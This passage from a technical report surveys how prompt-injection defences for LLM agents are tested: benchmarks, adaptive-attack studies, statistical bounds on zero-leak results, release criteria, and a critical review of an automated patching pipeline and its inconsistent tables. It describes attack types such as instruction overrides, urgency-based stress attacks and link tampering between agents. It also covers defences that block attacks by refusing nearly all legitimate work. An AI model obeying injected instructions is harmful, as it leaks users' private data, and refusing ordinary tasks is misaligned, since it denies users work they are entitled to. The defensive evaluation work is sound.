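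Lan and colleagues tested only web requests, using one small model, qwen2.5:7b, with a minimal system prompt and the secret already in its context. They chose these conditions to favour the attacker. They suggest that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they didn't test any. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to other agents. The finding that an agent can leak data while giving a harmless answer is more general, because tool calls and answers are separate outputs.

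### Testing the controls without the model

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) points out that an attack success rate can't show whether an attack failed because the model recognised it or because the software around the model blocked it. The difference matters when the team changes models, because if the old model refused every attack, the code that should have blocked a forbidden call may never have run.

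Testers should log attempted calls and blocked calls separately. They should also test each control with a short script in place of the model. The script makes the calls that a fully deceived model might make, such as emailing another customer's order to a stranger, adding a blind-copy recipient or requesting an outside web page, and all of them should fail.

A test script needs no persuasive attack text and gives the same result each time, so repeating an identical call adds little. Testers need to vary the calls. SalesBleed got past Salesforce's filter with unusual domain endings and character sequences, and a thousand tests with ordinary addresses would not have revealed that weakness.

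### Three measures that belong together

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, use three measures:

- Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.
- Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task, without harmful side effects.

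Each is misleading by itself. An agent that refuses everything never leaks, so its attack success rate is zero. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found a real defence that came close to this. They tested several defences with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and τ-bench. τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service conversations, to which they added data-stealing attacks. The sanitizer in the table is their own defence, a second model that rewrites each tool result to remove suspicious instructions.

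| Benchmark | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| AgentDojo | Injection detector | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| AgentDojo | Repeating the user's request | 86% | 67% | 28% |
| AgentDojo | Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| τ-bench | None | 52% | 47% | 56% |
| τ-bench | Injection detector | 7% | 6% | 0% |
| τ-bench | Sanitizer | 59% | 64% | 0% |

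On τ-bench, the detector stopped every attack, but the agent could then complete only 7% of its ordinary tasks, a loss that the attack success rate alone doesn't show.

An agent can also have a low attack success rate because its model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this was part of the reason the more capable models of 2024 were often easier to attack. If a team replaces a weak model with a better one, leaks may increase even if the controls stay the same.

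Benign utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when it is not under attack, doesn't measure how well the agent resists attacks. On AgentDojo, the unprotected agent completed 83% of its tasks but also followed more than half of the injected instructions.

Whether utility under attack measures security as well as usefulness depends on how strictly the testers score side effects. Bhagwatkar and colleagues count a task as solved whether or not the attack also worked. Under that rule, a sales assistant that answers the customer correctly but also copies the order to a stranger would pass. For the unprotected agent on AgentDojo, utility under attack and attack success add up to 108%, so in some runs the agent must have both solved the task and carried out the attack.

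None of these measures covers leaks that happen without an attacker, so testers also need to count canaries that reach the wrong person during legitimate tasks. AgentDAM measured this for web agents.

### What zero leaks proves

Suppose a team makes 40 attack attempts and sees no leak. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

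$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts with no leak | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Four clean attempts prove almost nothing, because an attack that works about half the time would fail four times in a row in one test out of 20. For larger numbers of attempts, the bound is close to $3/n$, so even 300 clean attempts can't rule out a success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who submitted 300 enquiries through the free web form would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

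Measurements of benign utility have the same uncertainty. If the assistant completes 36 of 40 test tasks, its measured rate is 90%, give or take about nine percentage points. If it completes 270 of 300, the rate is the same, but the margin of error is about three points. A team that runs only 40 test tasks can't reliably detect a five-point drop after a change.

The formula also assumes that the attempts represent what an attacker will do. Running one attack 300 times measures that attack precisely but tells you little about a differently worded one. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a test in which attackers try to extract a confidential value from an agent's context, acknowledges that its pooled rates depend on the wordings its authors chose. One privacy instruction reduced leaks from 31.9% to 0% because it forbade disclosure "in any form". When the instruction listed specific behaviours without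 that phrase, the leak rate was 48.8%.

A real attacker learns from each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first, and the bound can then be far too low. In one test from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote attacks against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and succeeded in none of 100 scenarios, with up to 150 queries for each. Treating the scenarios as independent attempts gives an upper bound of 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon itself wrote the attacks, it succeeded in 13 scenarios with the same query limit.

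Attempts against different targets aren't independent either. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same attacker failed in 35% of scenarios when it started each one without a record of what had worked before, but in only 5% when it could add successful methods to a collection shared across scenarios. An attack on one company's agent can therefore make the next company's agent easier to attack.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual rates were lower,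 probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An average over many scenarios is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular application, which could be one of the easy targets.

### Attackers who adapt

The strongest evidence against testing with a fixed list of attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 published defences that Willison described. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

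The researchers attacked each defence in a loop, scoring attack texts and using the best to write new ones. Depending on the defence, the texts came from a search program guided by a language model, a model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that uses the target's internal calculations, or people. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
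|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Marks text in the prompt or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scans text for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

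AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt defences and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The defences were the same in the adaptive tests, so the earlier scores mainly measured resistance to familiar attacks.

People were still the best attackers in late 2025. Together, the human participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that developers try to break their own defence by hand and give outside testers full details of it. They also warn that models used to score attacks can be fooled. Testers can avoid that problem when code can match a canary directly, but they should check paraphrased matches themselves.

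All 12 defences depend in some way on a model recognising or resisting the attack. None of them checks tool calls against a fixed policy, which is how Progent, CaMeL and FIDES work. Narisetty and colleagues followed up by testing Progent against an adaptive attack, designed to make its policy-writing model permit the malicious call. They ran the study three times, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and part of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% with it under the adaptive attack.

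This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers used one attack template, and they think its gentler wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it. No attack on the office tasks worked even without a defence, so those tasks couldn't show whether Progent helped. With Progent, utility under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security products on the same principle.

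*guardscope* (2026) calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, although Progent's developers had already attacked their own policy-writing model. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that another system, CoDA, kept the attack success rate on AgentDojo at 0% under adaptive attack when researchers supplied a correct policy for each task. The result supports enforcing rules in code, but the test did not cover the risk of someone writing the wrong rule.

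Simple checks in code have done well too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Code that checked each answer before the user received it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. But this code guards only the answer, and in Silent Egress nearly all the leaks went out through web requests. A test therefore has to attack every sink for which the application has a control.

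### AgentDojo and tests for leaks

Teams can start with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Shukla and colleagues also use to score their pipeline. An agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill, and must choose and call the right tools. The benchmark pairs its 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, which appear as instructions in the data the tools return.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
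|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo uses code to check the final state of its simulated setting, for example whether a payment went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks, and warned against treating it as fixed.

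Many researchers have nevertheless used its standard attacks, which stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues. Blocking all of them no longer distinguishes a strong defence from an adequate one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' sanitizer had a perfect score, but when they attacked it in three increasingly strong stages on the Slack tasks, 30% of the attacks succeeded.

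They also found errors in AgentDojo itself. Some injections replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, which made the task impossible even if the agent ignored the attacker. Some scoring rules failed an agent for sending an extra message, even though it had also sent the right one. Fixing these errors raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that renaming AgentDojo's tools barely changed the attack success rate but may have shifted benign utility.

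The problem was worse in ASB, the other benchmark on which Progent reported a large improvement. ASB adds the attacker's tool to the set the agent is about to use, then counts any call to it as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an unprotected agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. Most of the attacks that defences appeared to prevent on ASB therefore resulted from the benchmark's design.

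Another limitation of AgentDojo is that its overall attack success rate combines data theft with other goals, such as booking an expensive hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing a security code, so the average can hide how well or badly an agent protects private data.

Other tests measure leaks more directly. InjecAgent divides data theft into two steps, obtaining the data and sending it out. In *IterInject* (2026), which improves attacks after each failure, a MiniMax model obtained the data in 75% of cases but sent it out in 44.5%. For a DeepSeek model, the rates were 100% and 89.8%. Separate rates show a team where the attack stopped and whether a control on the sink had anything to block. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so an agent that refuses all work would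 get a perfect score.

Newer benchmarks use more realistic tools. AgentRedBench tests 215 scenarios involving permissions across 24 online business services. ClawSafety has 120 attacks on personal agents such as OpenClaw, with success rates of 40 to 75%. AgentCIScope covers oversharing that happens without an attack. None of them includes the sales assistant's own tools, records or email rule. A benchmark can help a team choose a model or a defence, but the team still has to test its own application.

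### How well current models resist

Model makers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The leading models now resist most familiar attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Kurakin and colleagues write that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

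Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can keep trying. VentureBeat reports that in one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's models have improved since then. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the June card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The meaning of such a figure depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeed and they are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed more than half the time. If attackers broke 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the model is far safer. The card for the newer Mythos 5.2 has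 a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the injection comes directly through the chat, but higher rates when it comes through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for the sales assistant because it reads strangers' text through a tool. In a note on its alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

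Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most detailed recent results for Google's models. Their attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and the best attacks so far, and can query the target up to 320 times in total. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted attacks written by Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 queries |
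|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's goal was a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutor. A model that would make that call might still refuse to send out a password, so these figures are not leak rates. The researchers also switched off the Gemini models' external protections. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those protections on, a version of their attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

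Gemini 4 Argon resisted far more attacks than the other models, so the choice of model clearly matters. But even Argon failed in about a third of the scenarios when the attacker had a few hundred attempts, so it still needs controls outside the model. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table need them even more.

### When to release and when to test again

The team should set its release criteria before it sees the results, because it's easy to explain away one leak when a launch date is close. For the sales assistant, the criteria could be:

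- No scripted call gets past a control in code.
- The API key and the discount limit never appear at any sink, and no customer's canary reaches another customer or a stranger.
- At least 300 varied attack attempts produce no leak, including attempts by a person who knows the design and has time to adapt.
- At least 300 legitimate tasks produce no accidental leak.
- Benign utility is no more than five percentage points below that of the unprotected version on the same tasks.
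- Every attack that worked on an earlier version now fails.

The figures of 300 and five points are judgements for this application, and a company that handles medical records would need stricter ones. If a leak would be intolerable even once in 1,000 attempts, no practical number of trials with a model can rule it out, so the team has to block the leak's route in code or disconnect the source.

One leaked canary should stop the release, even if every other run was clean. The testers first look for the step that should have blocked the leak. They fix that step instead of only blocking the attack's wording, then try several variations of the attack, since a filter that blocks one sentence will probably miss a reworded version. They then repeat the legitimate tasks, because a fix can stop the assistant from doing its work.

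Certain changes make the old results unreliable:

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed tool | It can add a sink or combine with existing tools | The map, scripted calls and all attacks |
| New model or version | It may obey text that the old one ignored | All attacks and legitimate tasks |
| New data source | It can bring in private data, untrusted text or both | New canaries, all attacks and affected tasks |
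| New allowlist entry | The destination may store or forward data | Requests to that destination, including redirects, and all attacks that could use it |

Changes to the prompt, the access rights or where replies appear, such as a move to Slack, also require a new test. Scripted tests can run after every code change because they are faster and cheaper than tests with the model.

An application can also become easier to attack even if it hasn't changed. Google continually catalogues new attacks on its Workspace products, using human testers and outside reports. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI uses the successful attacks to retrain the model and improve the safeguards around it, but says prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

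A small team can't run a programme on that scale, but it can repeat its full test every three months, add newly published attacks to its collection, and use the strongest model it can afford to write variations of them. If a test finds a leak in the live sales assistant, the team can switch off automatic sending and have salespeople check and send each email themselves until a fix passes the test.

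## An automated pipeline that scans, patches and retests applications

People hardened the sales assistant by hand, using a map, a series of code changes and a long test. A company with many agents, written by different teams in different frameworks, can't easily repeat that work for each one. In July 2026, Shukla and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel published a pipeline meant to automate it. It scans an application's source code for leakage paths, patches the code, attacks the patched version and uses the results to patch it again.

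In the paper's own tests, four of five applications stopped leaking altogether. However, some of the published figures contradict each other, and the pipeline did much worse on tasks from an outside benchmark. The arithmetic checks in this section are this report's own reading of the published tables.

### From scan to patch

The pipeline's analyzer examines prompt templates, tool definitions and the code that calls the tools. It builds the kind of labelled map described earlier and writes an audit report ranking the leakage paths by risk. For each path, the report lists the type of sink, the route the data takes and the smallest set of places in the code that a patch would have to change.

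The modifier then edits the application, using a language model for the prompt and context changes. It can apply five kinds of patch. The last column gives examples for the sales assistant.

| Patch | What the modifier changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts | Puts outside text between markers and adds fixed rules at the top | Mark each enquiry as data and forbid revealing the discount limit |
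| Stripped context | Cuts retrieved data down to what the next step needs | Drop the late-payment note before the model drafts a reply |
| Separated roles | Lets one part plan without risky tools and another carry out the plan | Keep the email tool away from the part that reads enquiries |
| Capability limits | Removes unneeded tools and restricts arguments and destinations | Delete the web tool and fix the email recipient in code |
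| Trimmed outgoing requests | Rewrites the code that builds a request so that it omits sensitive data | Send a courier the parcel number without the customer's name |

The modifier rewrites prompts to address specific findings. For example, if the analyzer finds that internal instructions can leak, the modifier adds a non-disclosure rule and deletes debugging identifiers from the prompt. Unlike capability limits, such rules work only if the model follows them.

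Role separation falls between the two. Code can enforce that the planning part passes on its plan in fixed fields marked as data. But the receiving part must also reject any field whose contents look like an instruction, and input filters keep failing to spot instructions.

One of the capability limits, a check that rejects tool arguments containing labelled data, could also block legitimate work. The labels record the type of data but not whose it is, so a strict version of the check would stop the sales assistant from confirming a customer's delivery address to that customer.

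Shukla and colleagues don't report how much each kind of patch contributed, so it's unclear whether an application stopped leaking because code now blocks the route or because the new prompt led the model to refuse.

### The retest loop

After each round of patches, the pipeline's validation module runs the application:

1. It replays every attack that worked in an earlier cycle.
2. A language model writes up to four new attacks in each of four categories. It knows which data to steal and through which sink, and it sees how its earlier attempts fared.
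3. The module repeats each attack and checks the replies, tool calls and outgoing requests. A leak in any repeat counts as a success for the attacker.
4. It runs legitimate tasks to find anything the patches broke.
5. It sends the successful attacks and broken tasks back to the modifier.

The loop ends when a cycle has no successful attacks and no broken tasks, or after ten cycles. Each category can therefore receive up to 40 new attacks per leakage path.

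The four categories are different ways of wording an attack. In a direct request, attackers openly ask for the protected data. In a basic jailbreak, they try to persuade the model to ignore its policy, and in an instruction override, they claim to replace the developer's instructions. In a stress-induced attack, they invoke urgency or danger, such as by claiming that somebody will be hurt unless the agent answers.

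Most of the validation code works for any application, but the team has to write an adapter and a detector for each one. The adapter feeds inputs to the application and monitors its tools, and the detector checks whatever comes out for the secret. The team therefore still has to decide what counts as a leak. If the detector doesn't check for the private late-payment note, the loop can report success even though the application leaks the note in every test.

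### The five applications

The network-monitoring assistant, whose leaked database password was mentioned in earlier sections, watches traffic on a mobile network. One agent finds phones with connection problems, and another moves them to different cells. The test attacks tried to obtain the password and also a phone user's approximate location, which they requested by claiming an emergency.

The HR assistant handles employees' requests in a fixed sequence of steps, such as checking a request, looking up records and routing the request for approval. It can search the company's employee database and the web. It did not strongly verify who was asking, so an injected instruction could make it show one employee another's leave balance and bonus records.

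The trip planner uses one agent to choose a city, a second to research it and a third to write an itinerary. Shukla and colleagues describe an attack in which someone studies the planner's answers, then alters the booking links in the file that the research agent passes to the itinerary agent. A traveller who clicks an altered link reaches a fake booking page containing their own leaked details.

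The other two applications are an email responder and an assistant for screening job candidates. Attackers hid instructions in incoming emails to extract the responder's configuration and other data. They also hid instructions in candidates' documents to extract other candidates' records. Shukla and colleagues refer readers to ATAG, their group's earlier work on attack graphs, for details of both applications, but the ATAG paper by Gandhi and colleagues describes the email responder and not the hiring assistant.

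All five designs are realistic, but the same group built or adapted them. None is a product that another team had written and already hardened as well as it could.

### Leaks before and after

Direct requests failed in every application even before hardening. The table shows how often the other attacks worked.

| Application | Basic jailbreak, before | Instruction override, before | Stress, before | After hardening |
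|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% | 15.3% | 34.7% | 0% in every category |
| HR assistant | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.0% | 0% in every category |
| Candidate hiring | 0% | 11.4% | 26.7% | 0% in every category |
| Trip planner | 7.2% | 18.9% | 44.7% | 0% in every category |
| Network monitoring | 10.3% | 13.2% | 58.4% | 7.4% for stress, 0% otherwise |

Stress was the most effective attack everywhere and the only one that still worked after hardening. A team that tested only with open requests would have found nothing wrong with any of the five.

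The abstract reports that the pipeline reduced leaks by 91% under stress. That figure comes from adding up the rates for all four categories, which total 81.9% before hardening and 7.4% after. For the network assistant's stress attacks alone, the rate fell from 58.4% to 7.4%, a reduction of 87%, which the body of the paper also reports.

That sum is not a leak rate, because four percentages added together can exceed 100%. If each category had the same number of attempts, the overall rate fell from about 20% to about 2%. That is still a 91% reduction, so the figure is a reasonable summary of all four categories, but the abstract reports it for the wrong category.

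The zeros are harder to interpret. The paper doesn't report how many attempts are behind each percentage, and rates such as 6.5% and 7.4% can't come from 40 attempts, where each leak would add 2.5 points. Even 40 attempts without a leak couldn't rule out a true rate of 7.2%, by the bound in the previous section. The modifier also changes the code between cycles, so the final version may have faced only four new attacks per category, along with the replays, and four attempts without a leak can't rule out a rate of 53%.

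The loop also patches each application against the same attack categories that the results cover. Shukla and colleagues don't describe testing these five applications on a separate set of attacks that someone else wrote and that was held back until the end. The zeros show that the pipeline can fix the leaks it finds, but they are weaker evidence of protection against attacks it didn't try.

### What the scan and the retest contribute

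Shukla and colleagues removed the modules one at a time to find out which ones matter. Each cell below gives the leak figure, followed by the share of legitimate tasks completed.

| Application | Full pipeline | Without the analyzer | Without validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% / 100% | 22.4% / 88.0% | 3.4% / 93.5% |
| HR assistant | 0% / 76.9% | 29.7% / 64.2% | 2.8% / 68.4% |
| Candidate hiring | 0% / 97.1% | 17.6% / 81.3% | 12.1% / 90.7% |
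| Trip planner | 0% / 100% | 36.8% / 86.4% | 5.8% / 92.3% |
| Network monitoring | 7.4% / 91.0% | 31.2% / 82.7% | 20.4% / 95.6% |

Without the analyzer, the modifier applied every kind of patch everywhere, which left more leaks and broke more tasks in all five applications. This is good evidence for mapping the routes before changing the code. Validation mattered most for the network and hiring assistants, where the initial patches left a substantial share of the leaks in place.

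Validation also repaired broken tasks in four applications. The exception was the network assistant, which completed more tasks without validation. Closing its last few leaks apparently reduced task completion more than closing the earlier ones.

Removing the modifier leaves the application unpatched, so its leak figures should match those from before hardening. If the category rates are again added up, the figures match for the HR and hiring assistants and nearly match for the email responder (50.3% against a sum of 50.0%). The table almost certainly swaps the values for the network assistant (listed as 70.8%) and the trip planner (listed as 81.9%), since their category rates add up to 81.9% and 70.8% respectively.

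The match also suggests that the other leak figures in this table are sums. If so, they are useful for comparing columns but don't show how often an attack worked. The accompanying text incorrectly says that removing validation raised leakage by up to 20.4 points. The network assistant's figure rose from 7.4% to 20.4%, an increase of 13 points.

None of these errors changes the direction of the results, but they suggest that nobody carefully checked the tables against each other. Small differences between figures therefore deserve little weight.

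### Legitimate tasks that stopped working

All five applications completed every legitimate test task before hardening. Afterwards, the HR assistant completed 76.9%. Shukla and colleagues point to its fixed sequence of steps, in which a patch that removes too much at an early step disrupts every later step. A check that can't distinguish an employee's own leave balance from a colleague's might add to the problem, since much of HR's work is giving employees their own information.

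The pipeline's stopping rule requires a cycle with no leaks and no broken tasks. According to the published figures, only the email responder and the trip planner met it. The HR and hiring assistants had broken tasks, and the network assistant had broken tasks and still leaked data.

The HR result also seems to rest on very few tasks. The paper reports completion rates of 76.9%, 38.5% and 23.1% for this application in different comparisons, which match 10, 5 and 3 out of 13. If there were 13 tasks, the true completion rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 92%. A company would need to run a few hundred of its own HR requests before deciding whether the loss was tolerable.

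### The limits the researchers state

Shukla and colleagues name three remaining weaknesses:

- Stress attacks still sometimes work.
- Their checks miss tampering that keeps a message between agents in the correct format.
- Applications with several users need stronger access checks and better separation of users' data than the pipeline enforces.

They recommend using the pipeline alongside run-time defences, and plan to add records of where messages between agents came from.

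The weakness in message checks applies to the trip planner. Replacing a booking link with another link keeps the format intact, so the checks should miss the attack the paper describes for this application. The reported 0% covers four ways of wording a malicious prompt and probably does not cover the link swap. The link swap also requires control of the channel between two agents, although the paper's general description of the attacker rules out access to the application's internals.

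The HR assistant has a similar problem. Its leak came from a missing access check, and the researchers say the pipeline doesn't enforce strong enough checks. The 0% result may therefore mean that the patched prompt and tools resisted the test attacks, while the database would still return anyone's records. Taking the employee's identity from the login session, as the sales assistant's order lookup does, would fix the cause.

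### AgentDojo with 54 cases

The only test on tasks from outside the group used AgentDojo. Shukla and colleagues say they ran all 629 of its pairs of user task and attack, and compared their pipeline with AgentDojo's "default" defence. Their percentages don't fit 629 cases. For example, Slack has 105 pairs, and no whole number out of 105 gives the 50.0% or 90.0% that the paper reports for it.

The percentages do fit 54 cases. Two user tasks from each setting, paired with every attacker goal for that setting, would give 12 office, 14 travel, 10 Slack and 18 banking cases. Every percentage for the individual settings then becomes a whole number:

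| Setting | Cases | User tasks completed under attack, default | Same, hardened | Attacks resisted, default | Same, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 12 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Travel | 14 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Slack | 10 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Banking | 18 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 54 | 20 (37.0%) | 39 (72.2%) | 35 (64.8%) | 40 (74.1%) |

Three of the four totals match the paper. For the default defence's security, the paper gives 66.7%, or 36 of 54, but its rows add up to 35. The security gain is therefore 9.3 points based on the rows and 7.4 points based on the printed totals.

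A small sample would also explain why both defences scored 100% on legitimate tasks when there was no attack, since a perfect score is much easier to get on eight tasks than on 97. When Costa and colleagues ran all 97 tasks with GPT-4o, even an unprotected agent completed only 70% of the travel tasks and 75% of the office tasks.

With 54 cases, the 7.4-point security gain has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so both it and the corrected gain of 9.3 points could easily be chance. The 35.2-point gain in tasks completed under attack has a similar margin and is clearly above zero. That margin is probably too narrow, though, because each user task appears in five to nine cases, and one task that suits the pipeline could account for several of the extra successes.

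It's also unclear which defence the pipeline was compared with. Debenedetti and colleagues tested four defences when they introduced AgentDojo and called none of them the default. Shukla and colleagues say that the default defence in their comparison blocks attacks through "blanket refusal", which resembles the injection detector that stops the agent whenever it flags something. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a stronger defence, in which the model chose the tools it needed before it read any outside text. This cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o to 7.5% on the whole benchmark.

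By contrast, 14 of AgentDojo's 54 standard attacks (26%) succeeded against the hardened agent, even though they were already two years old and did not adapt to the defence. Either the patches suit the group's own applications better than other people's, or the loop's attacks made those applications look safer than they were. A team considering this approach should expect a result closer to AgentDojo's until it has tested its own application.

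### The comparison with FIDES

Shukla and colleagues also compared their pipeline with FIDES, Microsoft's system that labels data and blocks tool calls that break a policy. They say the comparison is about practical drawbacks, and they credit FIDES with strong formal protection. The table gives the shares of legitimate tasks completed and, for FIDES, the "hallucination rate", the share of outputs with unsupported content. The last column repeats the pipeline's task success from the test that removed modules.

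| Application | Tasks, FIDES | Tasks, pipeline | Hallucination, FIDES | Tasks, pipeline, in the module test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email responder | 0% | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HR assistant | 38.5% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Candidate hiring | 0% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Network monitoring | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Trip planner | 80.0% | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The last two columns are identical, almost certainly because the pipeline's success rates were copied into the column for FIDES's hallucination rates. The figures make little sense as hallucination rates, since the trip planner could hardly complete 80% of its tasks correctly while hallucinating in every answer. The network assistant's success rate with the pipeline also changes from 91.0% to 100% between the two tests, without explanation.

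The task results for FIDES may be genuine, but they are hard to interpret. Shukla and colleagues call the system "modified FIDES" in the table's caption but don't explain the modification. The results also depend on the labels and policies, which they chose but didn't publish. They ran the test themselves and were promoting the rival system. They give no leak rates for FIDES, so the comparison shows its drawbacks but not how well it prevents leaks.

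In the tests by Costa and colleagues, FIDES still completed about half of its legitimate tasks with policy checks on. Completing no tasks in two applications suggests that the set-up was wrong or unusually strict. The email responder, for example, would score zero under a policy that banned every action influenced by an email, because that policy would block all replies. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender as a permitted reader of it, so a policy based on permitted readers would let the agent send the sender a reply drawn from that email.

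But strict defences do sometimes fail this badly. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that sets its plan before reading any data, and ran it on the AgentDyn benchmark, where it completed none of 60 legitimate tasks with either of two models. Some AgentDyn tasks require the agent to follow legitimate instructions that it finds in outside text, and it can't do that if its plan is already set. An assistant that decides what to do from incoming emails may have the same problem with FIDES.

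The comparison also leaves out human approval. FIDES became available in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. In an example from Microsoft (2026), an agent that sorts reports of software faults reads a malicious report and then opens a private file. FIDES stops it from posting the contents publicly or changing any files based on the report. With one setting, FIDES asks a person to approve either action instead of blocking it, which is much less disruptive than letting the task fail.

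On this evidence, a poorly fitted FIDES can make an application useless, but the comparison isn't a fair test of FIDES. In a fair test, the evaluators would publish the labels and policies, let the FIDES developers correct them, and report leaks, completed tasks and approvals for both systems.

### Other tools that patch agents

Nobody appears to have replicated the pipeline's results, and its code does not seem to be public. The Hugging Face page for the paper by Shukla and colleagues does not link to any models, datasets or demonstrations.

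The closest alternative is a system that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026. It rewrites an agent's harness, which is all the code around the model, including prompts, checks on tool calls and extra model calls. It starts from records of failed runs, whereas the Ben-Gurion pipeline starts from a map of leakage paths. One model diagnoses the failures and another writes a new version of the harness. The system keeps a tree of versions so it can return to an older one if a change turns out badly.

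Two rules keep the system from improving safety through refusals. A version can serve as the basis for later ones only if it keeps at least 80% of the original's successes on each measure of usefulness. The system also writes new attacks against its best versions and keeps only those that succeed while the user's task still works.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 50.4% to 3.0%, and the agent completed 28 of 60 legitimate tasks, up from 27. An equally long search without the new attacks found no version that was at least as useful as the finished harness on every measure and had an attack success rate below 26%. The finished harness also cut the attack success rate with another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 32.1% to 0.9%.

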